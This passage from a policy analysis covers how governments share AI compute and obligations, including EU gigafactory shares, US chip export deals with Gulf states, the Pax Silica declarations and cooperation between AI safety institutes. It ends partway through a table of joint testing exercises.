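Gigafactories offer a smaller share of their computing time to countries that cannot pay. The EU's share, which is open to users from all member countries, falls from as much as 50 per cent to at most 17 per cent. That could still be a lot of compute, since 17 per cent of a 100,000-chip site is more chips than LUMI has. But most of the computing time would belong to the consortium, and the host country would have its own share. El Derecho reports that 18 EU countries are buying time jointly with EuroHPC, which leaves nine without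 a national share.

The fairness of the supercomputer programme therefore depends less on the formula for dividing time than on the common budget that pays for half of it. An alliance of, say, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom has no such budget. Its members could instead agree to open a fixed share of every shared machine, perhaps a fifth, to researchers from all member countries, whoever had paid for it.

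## United States chip deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

EuroHPC's members buy American chips on whatever export terms the United States sets. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to set those terms worldwide with a single rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May and negotiated separately with Gulf governments, starting with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither state has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so they are partners rather than treaty allies. Formal allies might get easier terms but could face the same bargaining problems.

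### Common terms in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Each remaining country, in the middle group, could import computing power equal to about 50,000 H100 chips by the end of 2027. Individual companies could apply for more if they met American security standards. A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, so the United States was offering every government in the group much the same exchange.

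The middle group included 17 of the 27 EU countries. Poland, a NATO member, had the same cap as the Emirates. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that allies objected because nobody had explained whether their politics, a technical risk or their planned use of the chips had kept them out.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

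No new agreement replaced the rule for most allies. An older worldwide licence requirement formally remains, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforced it only for certain destinations and buyers, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). These were mainly countries on its lists for national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, and companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate. Poland avoided the cap without accepting any duty in return. The Gulf states still needed licences, so Washington could still ask them for something in return.

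### Who gets the chips and who runs them

The first large Gulf arrangement was between companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, which has close ties to the government. That September the United States approved chips for a G42 data centre in the Emirates where Microsoft runs its own cloud.

President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025 produced a much larger plan. G42 would build and pay for Stargate UAE, starting with a one-gigawatt cluster of about 100,000 GB300 chips. Chavez expected OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms to run the AI systems there. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain announced two projects that month. One was a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which would run the cloud. Humain would own and run the other alone, using Nvidia's chips.

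The volumes come from sources of very different weight.

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | All buyers in the Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year | Press reports of a preliminary agreement |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 at first, then hundreds of thousands over five years | Company plans |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Published approval |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Published approval |
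| July 2026 | Approved buyers in the Emirates | No ceiling | Published rule |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Published announcement |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* contains the two approvals, each for 35,000 chips. Pietsch (2025) reported them on 19 November 2025 in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Running nonstop, 35,000 chips would provide about 307 million GPU-hours a year, more than three times LUMI's total, and the chips are much faster than LUMI's. But 35,000 is only 7 per cent of the half-million chips a year that the Emirates reportedly expected.

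If one GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s for training, 35,000 of them equal 87,500 H100s, which is more than the abandoned rule's ordinary cap for a country in the middle group and slightly less than its doubled cap. The first separate deals therefore allowed one company in each country roughly as much computing power as the rule would have allowed a whole country in return for a government agreement.

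In July 2026 BIS went much further for the Emirates, moving the country onto the export list that contains many close American allies and letting approved buyers there receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved buyers are Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Other state-owned Emirati companies have to apply, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

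For G42 and Core42, this access expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. They might only have to incorporate in an American state, or they might have to sell a majority stake. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure the companies for it.

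Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption. On 1 December 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) still gave 35,000 chips as the volume approved for each of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. That figure is no longer a limit for the Emirates, because the July rule has no ceiling. Humain is still planning to expand. In October it announced another 84 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

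All these figures describe permissions or plans, and none of the announcements gives the number of chips delivered. An ally that counted licensed chips as delivered could credit its partner with computing power that never arrived.

### Security duties, inspection and penalties

The U.S. Department of Commerce made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists controls on physical and remote access and "know your customer" checks, in which a data centre verifies who is renting its chips. The department compares these terms with its earlier deals in the region, so G42 and Humain probably accepted something similar.

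Before the approvals, Chavez expected the licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff, require auditable logs, and give the United States a right to inspect. Officials have confirmed only part of this. BIS has promised to monitor both companies continuously and has an export control officer in the Emirates. But neither the November statement nor the July rule describes how often anyone inspects a G42 data centre, or what an inspector may see.

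More is known about the older contract between Microsoft and G42, although its text is also secret. The two governments helped negotiate it. According to Chavez, a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, though the contract did not require either step. The contract appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, so G42 can have projects outside it.

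The approvals and the July rule set no penalties specific to G42 or Humain. Ordinary export law provides for fines and prison sentences, but the United States' main threat is to stop further deliveries. Chavez considers this a poor substitute for regular oversight, because Washington would stop deliveries only after the damage was done and would itself suffer politically and financially. Stopping deliveries would also leave Humain with the chips it had already installed.

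The published duties cover only the security of the chips and control over who uses them, two of the five kinds of safety obligation that allies might negotiate. No published term requires the Emirates or Saudi Arabia to test models trained on their territory, report AI incidents or limit the size of training runs. The deals are therefore better evidence that a supplier can attach security duties to chips than that it can obtain the wider safety duties.

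Data centers in the Gulf are at risk of physical attack as well as theft. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two AWS facilities in the Emirates. AWS said in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its Emirati zones. A customer with a share of a cluster there would need to know whether it would get computing time elsewhere after an attack, and allies could settle that in an agreement in advance.

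### Investment as the partner's contribution

The Gulf states pay for their chips, so the United States mainly contributes permission to buy them, and it wants investment in return. On the day of the July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reported that the Emirates had reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. Earlier, when the first licences arrived, the Emirati ambassador's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) listed investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories as part of the partnership.

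The July announcement gives no ratio, sum or deadline. "Matching" could mean equal dollars, equal megawatts or equal numbers of chips, and the results would be very different. Core42 is expanding a site in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. Counted megawatt for megawatt, those two sites would match 8 per cent of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If those stakes counted too, the Emirates might already have matched much more, but nobody has published a rule for converting shares in a company into data-centre capacity.

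The investment totals that governments announce cover much more than chips. EnterpriseAM gives the Emirati investment pledge as $1.4 trillion, and the July rule values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, including aviation, metals and energy. The 2025 approval for Humain does not mention a Saudi investment in return. Qatar's AI partnership calls for "reciprocal investments", but Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* found no financial commitments in the official report of the signing. The public record therefore shows that investment was part of the bargain, at least with the Emirates, but not how many chips a given investment secured.

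Investment is also an odd kind of payment, because the investor keeps what it buys. ESA gave NASA connecting modules for the space station in return for a launch. If the Emirates puts $10 billion into American data centres, however, it owns those assets and can expect to earn money from them. Its real cost is any extra return it could have earned elsewhere, which may be little or nothing. The benefit to the United States is also smaller than $10 billion if Emirati funds would have invested there anyway. Crediting the full sum in a ledger would therefore greatly overstate the contribution.

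### Terms for other buyers

Most countries have neither the Gulf's capital nor its bargaining power. For them, the Trump administration set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It later renamed it the American SI Exports Program, after "super intelligence", its preferred term. Under the program, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular industries.

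The Commerce Department received 78 applications and in November 2026 chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies. The chosen groups are not automatically given contracts, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The department's staff market the packages abroad, and the exporters can get faster licence decisions and access to federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also form a group for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs.

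A buyer in this scheme chooses from a catalogue, so its government does not have to negotiate a treaty. Security comes as part of the product instead of as a duty between states. This is much quicker than bargaining over each country's obligations, but it leaves the buyer with little say over the terms and gives the exporter a reason to keep security requirements light enough to win the sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the scheme as a tool of economic statecraft and stop approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The United States gains no influence over a buyer by supporting a sale that would have happened regardless.

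The administration has meanwhile brought back licence requirements for more countries. The November 2026 interim rule that restricts remote access for Chinese companies also requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Countries again fall into roughly three groups. Most allies can buy without a licence, a second group must apply for one or make a deal, and China faces the tightest controls. The published cap and the standard route to a higher one no longer exist.

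### The case for separate deals

Separate deals let Washington ask more of the partners that worry it most. The arrangement with Microsoft, for example, dealt with G42's past ties to Huawei. The Diffusion Rule put Poland and the Emirates in the same middle group and could distinguish between them only through the agreements it invited each government to sign. The July rule can also be more precise than a national cap because it approves some buyers in the Emirates and not others.

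The administration presents the deals as a way to keep the Gulf on American technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted the entire world to run on American chips, clouds and algorithms, according to a note in CSET's summary. The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the Emirates' military cooperation, including support in the war with Iran, and their commitment to prevent the diversion of technology. The department has an interest in defending its own decisions and has not published evidence on how well the Emirati safeguards work. The argument for keeping the Gulf on American technology is stronger, because Chinese companies also sell chips and cloud services in the Middle East.

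Speed is a weaker argument for separate deals than it seems. After the May 2025 announcements, Washington took six months to approve the first 35,000 chips for each company, and 14 months to let the Emirates' main buyers import without licences. That is quicker than the space station's treaty but slower than opening a catalogue to any buyer, and the delay affected projects that already had American companies and ample capital behind them.

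The clearest gain for the United States is leverage. The April 2027 deadline lets it review G42's access without having to prove a breach, much as Eisenhower could hold back planes from Chiang. The same power makes the deals less reliable for the partner. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Three days later the Commerce Department announced that up to 200,000 chips could go to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. A partner planning a campus for the 2030s can't tell which of these policies will last.

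### Secrecy, uneven safeguards and competing demands

Export licence records are normally confidential. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the public learned of those approvals only because the Republican chair of a congressional committee used a legal power to release them. If the conditions on G42's chips were equally hard to see, Japan and the Netherlands, which are not parties to the Gulf deals, could not judge whether the conditions were strict enough to protect technology they had helped to supply. Some secrecy about the layout of a guarded data centre makes sense, but secrecy about the kinds of duty a buyer accepts is much harder to justify, since the Qatari announcement listed several without apparent harm.

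Safeguards also varied between deals, but not according to risk. In October 2025, Chavez found the most detailed oversight in the Microsoft deal, where an American company already ran the systems, and the least in Humain's Nvidia project, where the Saudi company would own and run everything and the United States would have the hardest time seeing what happened. He attributed the difference to how closely American officials were involved in each negotiation. The licence conditions of November 2025 may have narrowed the gap, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

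Even a careful deal can weaken as a data centre grows. Chavez describes a site that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and adds a few thousand at a time, along with more power and another building. Each addition looks minor, but five additions of 5,000 chips would make the site a quarter larger than the one officials had reviewed. Allies could prevent unreviewed growth by requiring a new review whenever a site's total capacity passes a fixed level.

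Each deal also sets a precedent for the next. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists a regulatory precedent among the American gains from the 2025 approvals, but partners can use precedents too. G42 and Humain received identical ceilings on the same day. A year later, Qatar obtained 100,000 chips for its national company alone, nearly three times Humain's ceiling. No published document shows Saudi Arabia asking for Qatar's volume or the Emirates' exemption, but it has good reason to ask. If Washington grants each such request, the result will be much the same as under a best-terms clause.

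Chavez, writing for CSET, proposes a common American framework with room for differences. Washington would publish four tests: how closely a country's strategy aligns with its own, what the chips are for, whether local institutions can enforce the rules, and how large the project is. Close allies with good records would get access by default if they kept out Chinese hardware, prevented diversion and attested to civilian use. Countries with weaker institutions would face outside audits, monitoring of the systems while they run, and limits on access to the most advanced technology. They would get no chips while the main risks remained.

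Such a framework would address the allies' complaint about the Diffusion Rule, since a government could see which test it had failed. It would also give Washington a principled reason to refuse when one partner demanded another's terms. But an administration could still define "strategic alignment" however it wanted. The Emirates' status in July 2026 rested partly on its help in a war, which has little to do with whether a data centre is secure. The United States alone would also write and apply the tests, so a partner that disputed its rating would have no joint body to appeal to.

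## Pax Silica: a common declaration alongside bilateral technology deals

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a short declaration that every member signs, while the United States continues to negotiate with each member separately about chips, research and investment. The International Space Station's partners also combined a common text with separate deals, but their common text is a binding treaty, while Pax Silica's members have signed only statements of intent. A partner that wants a firm promise of computing power must still secure it in a separate deal with the United States.

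### What the signatories promise

The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) includes the full text of the declaration. The signatories encourage partnerships at every level of the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips, compute and frontier models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find more reliable suppliers. They also plan to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, but do not name China or any other country as the cause.

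The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government therefore keeps its own export rules, and there is no agreed common list of controlled goods. If Japan restricts the sale of a chip-making machine and another signatory sells a similar one freely, neither has broken the declaration.

The clause that comes closest to sharing compute is weaker still. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, so a government that delivered no chips could still claim to have tried. The clause sets no quantity, price or date, and it does not define a trusted partner or state that every signatory is one. By contrast, the American rule of July 2026 for the Emirates lists the buyers that can import advanced chips without a licence.

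The declaration describes trustworthy AI systems as essential but sets no standard for them. It does not require anyone to test models, report incidents or limit training. It also has no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for joining and leaving.

The paper *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish foreign-policy think tank, describes the declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world. The paper points out that the declaration adds no new semiconductor policy. On this reading, Washington gave a common name to existing deals. The United States had already aligned export controls with Japan and the Netherlands, made industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea, and signed mining agreements with several countries.

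### From seven signatories to 25

Seven countries signed the declaration at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. With bilateral agreements instead, the United States would have needed 24 negotiations to reach every other signatory, and an agreement between every pair of signatories would have taken 300.

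Membership counts vary because some participants have not signed the declaration. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Without Taiwan, which has not signed, Bean's count matches ITIF's 25. Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, takes part through a bilateral text with Washington. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that Taiwan's representative office in the United States and its American counterpart issued a joint statement endorsing the declaration.

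The EU took longest to decide. On 27 March 2026 its member states' ambassadors failed to approve a mandate for the Commission to negotiate with Washington, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* named France as the country that would have voted against. France told the news agency that it was not alone, and that seven other governments also wanted more explanation and objected to the American refusal to negotiate (Agence Europe, *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors*, 2026). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France also objected more broadly that the pact would colonise Europe and contradict the EU's plans for technological sovereignty.

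The Commission then offered guarantees about the initiative's governance and the member states' role in it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The ambassadors approved EU participation on 3 June without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)). Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed the declaration at the State Department on 23 June, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The Commission announced the signature two days later in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

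The delay does not seem to have changed the declaration. Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reports that Lithuania was still planning to join in September. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, the copy on its website, has the same wording as the December 2025 original. France and its supporters may have gained more influence over how the EU takes part, but new members apparently still sign the text that Washington and the first members agreed on.

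Europe also gave up some of its bargaining power by joining Pax Silica piecemeal. In the Intelsat talks of 1963 and 1964, European governments negotiated as a bloc and won a promise to revise the terms later. The Commission urged governments to join Pax Silica as a bloc too, but Sweden and Finland had already signed individually, and Germany and the Netherlands signed on the same day as the EU. The Netherlands produces some of the most important chip-making equipment, so its signature was probably worth more to Washington than most.

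A non-binding text is quick to join because parliaments do not have to ratify it. Pax Silica went from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, while the space station's 1998 treaty took more than seven years to enter into force for Europe. But no parliament has committed any money or accepted any duty under Pax Silica. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published assessment of the effects. Members of parliament who never debated the scheme may be reluctant to fund its projects.

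The pattern fits Thompson and Verdier's expectation that states will agree on shallow common terms and make separate deals for anything demanding. The common terms here require so little that almost any friendly government could accept them.

At the June summit, the United States also gathered signatures for a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government could keep that commitment and still require safety tests, but it could also cite the statement as a reason not to require them. The initiative's largest common text on AI policy therefore does little to help anyone who wants to add safety obligations.

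### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries went slightly further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which defines what they want to protect. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Fifteen of the first declaration's 25 signatories did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the text. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

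The ten governments describe sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage". They describe critical infrastructure as the ports, transport, energy and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on, along with the digital platforms that manage them.

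Model weights would plausibly count as sensitive technology, because they are software that a thief could use immediately. But the signatories do not list weights, particular chips or any performance threshold, so two governments could accept the definition and disagree about whether it covers an older Nvidia chip. They would need a shared list before customs officers in both countries could stop the same shipment.

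The signatories did not fully agree on vocabulary either. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence to some participants.

The more practical step is the State Department's proposal for five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last could become a place to negotiate data-centre standards or incident reports, though nobody has yet published its tasks or a timetable. The governments have resolved to set up the groups, but until they do, the declaration adds definitions but no duties.

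VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials talked in September about an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet working in November. Neither Pax Silica declaration provides for such a mechanism, but if two rivals can discuss one, allies who share chips and data centres could presumably agree on one too.

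### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States has also signed Technology Prosperity Deals with individual partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. These memoranda cover cooperation on AI, quantum computing and other technologies. The British deal dates from September 2025 and the Japanese one from October, so both predate Pax Silica. In a statement signed on the eve of the December summit, Japan and the United States described such bilateral work as groundwork for engaging other partners together.

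The British and Japanese deals are more specific about AI testing than the common declarations. Each encourages the signatories' government AI institutes to work together on measuring and evaluating models. The British deal also mentions helping researchers access compute. The table compares the British deal with the two declarations on the points that matter most to allies who want to share compute and safety duties.

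| | Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing | No duty | No duty, but a proposed working group on AI security | Cooperation between the two AI institutes |
| Access to compute | "Will endeavor" to give trusted partners access | Recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to technology | Aims to make access easier for researchers, with no set amount |
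| Public funding | No sum | No sum | No sum |

The bilateral deal is stronger than the declaration on testing, because it names the bodies that should do it, but not much stronger on compute. A British university could not use the deal to claim even 1,000 GPU-hours, whereas a Czech university can apply for part of a national share of LUMI that its government has already paid for.

The British deal also shows how easily the stronger partner can withhold cooperation. In December 2025 the United States paused work under the deal because it was dissatisfied with progress in wider trade talks. Britain signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same month, but the declaration gave it no body to complain to and no agreed grounds for objecting. If the declaration had included a rule on when a member could suspend technology cooperation, Britain could at least have asked the other signatories for support.

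### What the United States does as lead party

The US State Department hosted Pax Silica's founding meeting in December and a second summit in June, and Helberg called the November gathering in San Francisco. He told the *Financial Times* that he started the initiative because groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, as XYZ reports. Members of those groups take turns hosting, but Pax Silica's founding text does not specify who should call meetings or set their agenda, so in practice the United States does both.

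The declaration also has no admission rule. The State Department publishes the list of signatories and named the ten that joined in June. Bean notes that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Canada has hydroelectric power and leading AI researchers, so its absence is hard to explain by a lack of anything to contribute. Without published criteria, a government outside the group cannot tell whether it failed to meet a requirement or fell out with Washington. Allies made the same complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule.

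Projects also seem to start with American diplomats. After the first signing, the United States ordered its embassies and consulates to help turn the pledge into projects, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. This gives the United States an early say in which ideas go forward, though each host government still has to agree.

The most advanced proposal is the Philippine government's plan for a 1,620-hectare industrial hub for advanced electronics manufacturing in New Clark City, north of Manila. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes the hub as the first such site among the members and reports controversy over possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities. The Philippines has signed the common declaration, but in November the framework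 agreement for the hub was still unsigned. The country's Board of Investments expected to complete it by the end of the year.

The hub is an example of a contribution in kind, because the Philippines would supply land, and perhaps roads and electricity, to a supply chain that serves every member. If a Korean company then built a factory there and sold its products to American data centres, all three countries would benefit, but the common declaration would not record what the Philippines had provided or what it should receive. The framework agreement may settle this between Manila and Washington, but Japan and Australia would have no part in the valuation, even if the hub also served their companies.

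No published Pax Silica document sets up a record of members' contributions like the ones EuroHPC and the space station's partners keep. Pax Silica has no common budget or shared machine, so its members have had less need for such a record. They would need one as soon as they agreed that members who contribute land or minerals should receive computing time in return.

### Membership and access to compute

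The US government could most easily share its own supercomputers, because private companies own most other American compute. In November 2025 President Trump issued an executive order for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use federal supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) says the order details how American companies can get access to these machines, but has one sentence on international partners, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

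Sofi's article in the defence publication War on the Rocks is about Australia and the United Kingdom, which form the AUKUS security partnership with the United States. AUKUS covers advanced military technology as well as submarines. Sofi contrasts the two countries' position with the Manhattan Project, which brought allied scientists to Los Alamos because the United States needed them. Both countries were among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, but in March 2026, three months after they signed, Sofi still considered them locked out.

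The order came a few weeks before Pax Silica, so it did not break an existing American promise. It also allows Washington to admit allies later. But Australia and Britain have close to the strongest case for access, since both are military allies that already exchange secret intelligence with the United States. If the Energy Department had given much weight to signing the declaration, they should have been among the first to benefit.

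Chip exports also have not followed membership in Pax Silica. The United States approved 35,000 advanced chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, before the Emirates had joined. Washington began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore in November 2026, the same month that Singapore, a founding signatory, joined the declaration in San Francisco.

Qatar is a possible exception. It signed in San Francisco on 15 November, and eight days later the Commerce Department announced a large volume of chips for data centres there. Membership may have helped Qatar's case, but the chips came through a separate agreement with its own security terms. American officials appear to base chip supply decisions on smuggling risks, investment and who will run the data centre, none of which is settled by membership in Pax Silica.

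### Coordination and dependence

Supporters of Pax Silica can point out that a separate American deal with each country does not help Japan and South Korea coordinate their export controls with each other. Regular meetings and a shared definition of sensitive technology could make that easier, even without binding duties. Bean acknowledges the criticism that the initiative is unfocused and centred on the United States, but regards it as the best placed of such groupings. The Commission expects more opportunities for European companies.

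The strongest evidence for this view would be a joint project or a change in a member's export rules that would not have happened without the initiative. So far the initiative has produced signatures, definitions and plans for working groups. It is less than a year old, so it is early to expect an industrial hub, but members could already have agreed on a list of controlled goods if they had wanted one.

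Critics argue that the scheme makes its members more dependent on Washington. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article from the French site Mediapart, calls the EU's accession an advanced form of vassalage. It quotes Benjamin Bürbaumer, a political economist in Bordeaux, who thinks the United States wants to secure the entire AI value chain, from raw materials to paying customers. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers in India have called the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

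The declaration itself cannot create much dependence, because it obliges nobody to buy American technology. Most members already depend on the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia has no credible path to self-sufficiency and has confused hosting data centres with controlling frontier AI. A government in that position loses little by signing, and it may learn more about American plans.

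The greater risk is that members stop investing in alternatives. Helberg presents Pax Silica as an American alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which emphasises "digital sovereignty". He objects that digital sovereignty could lead states to spend money on inefficient duplicates of what others already have. But a second supplier protects customers if the first cuts them off. Middle powers would give up bargaining power for very little if they dropped their plans to build AI without the United States in return for a promise to "endeavor".

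Members could reduce that risk by using the common text to limit the lead party as well as outsiders. In San Francisco they called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply-chain disruption, but did not agree on what to do if another member caused the disruption. Even a modest rule would help, such as requiring 90 days' notice before a government suspends chip deliveries or cloud access to another signatory. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be well placed to ask for it, because the United States needs their factories and equipment for the supply chain it wants to protect.

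## AI safety institutes: joint testing and information sharing between governments

The American technology deals with Britain and Japan leave AI testing to each country's AI safety institute. These institutes are public bodies whose technical staff examine advanced models and advise governments and developers on the risks. Most have no power to stop a release. They work together through an international network and a growing number of separate agreements, but neither requires one government to tell another about a dangerous model or an incident.

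### Why access to unreleased models is scarce

To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an institute builds practice targets, gives the model the tools an attacker would have, and records how far it gets. The institute may ask the developer to switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Anyone with enough money and skill can run a version of this test on a released model, but only the developer can grant access before release. The results are most useful before release, because the developer can still fix the model and governments can prepare for what it can do.

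An institute can hire staff and rent compute, but it depends on developers for access to their models. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She had an interest in promoting a British institution, but the demand is plausible because most countries have no frontier developer and little to offer one in return for early access.

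### A network without obligations

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members "plan to" work towards common testing practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of their own tests "as appropriate".

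The members therefore have no obligations to one another, and an institute that found a serious flaw and kept it secret would not have broken any promise. The statement also sets no budget, voting rule or procedure for requesting another member's results.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The new name describes a narrower task. This probably makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to stay in, because members can agree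 on how to measure a model's abilities without agreeing on which abilities are too dangerous.

Britain's role is also more limited than NASA's on the space station. The mission statement gives a coordinator no powers, so Britain can call meetings and draft documents but cannot make another institute test a model.

The network's members, still including the United States, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping adequate logs.

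### Three joint exercises

The members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role, counts three published exercises and finds none after July 2025.

| Exercise | Institutes | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
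| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Whether safeguards work in ten languages |
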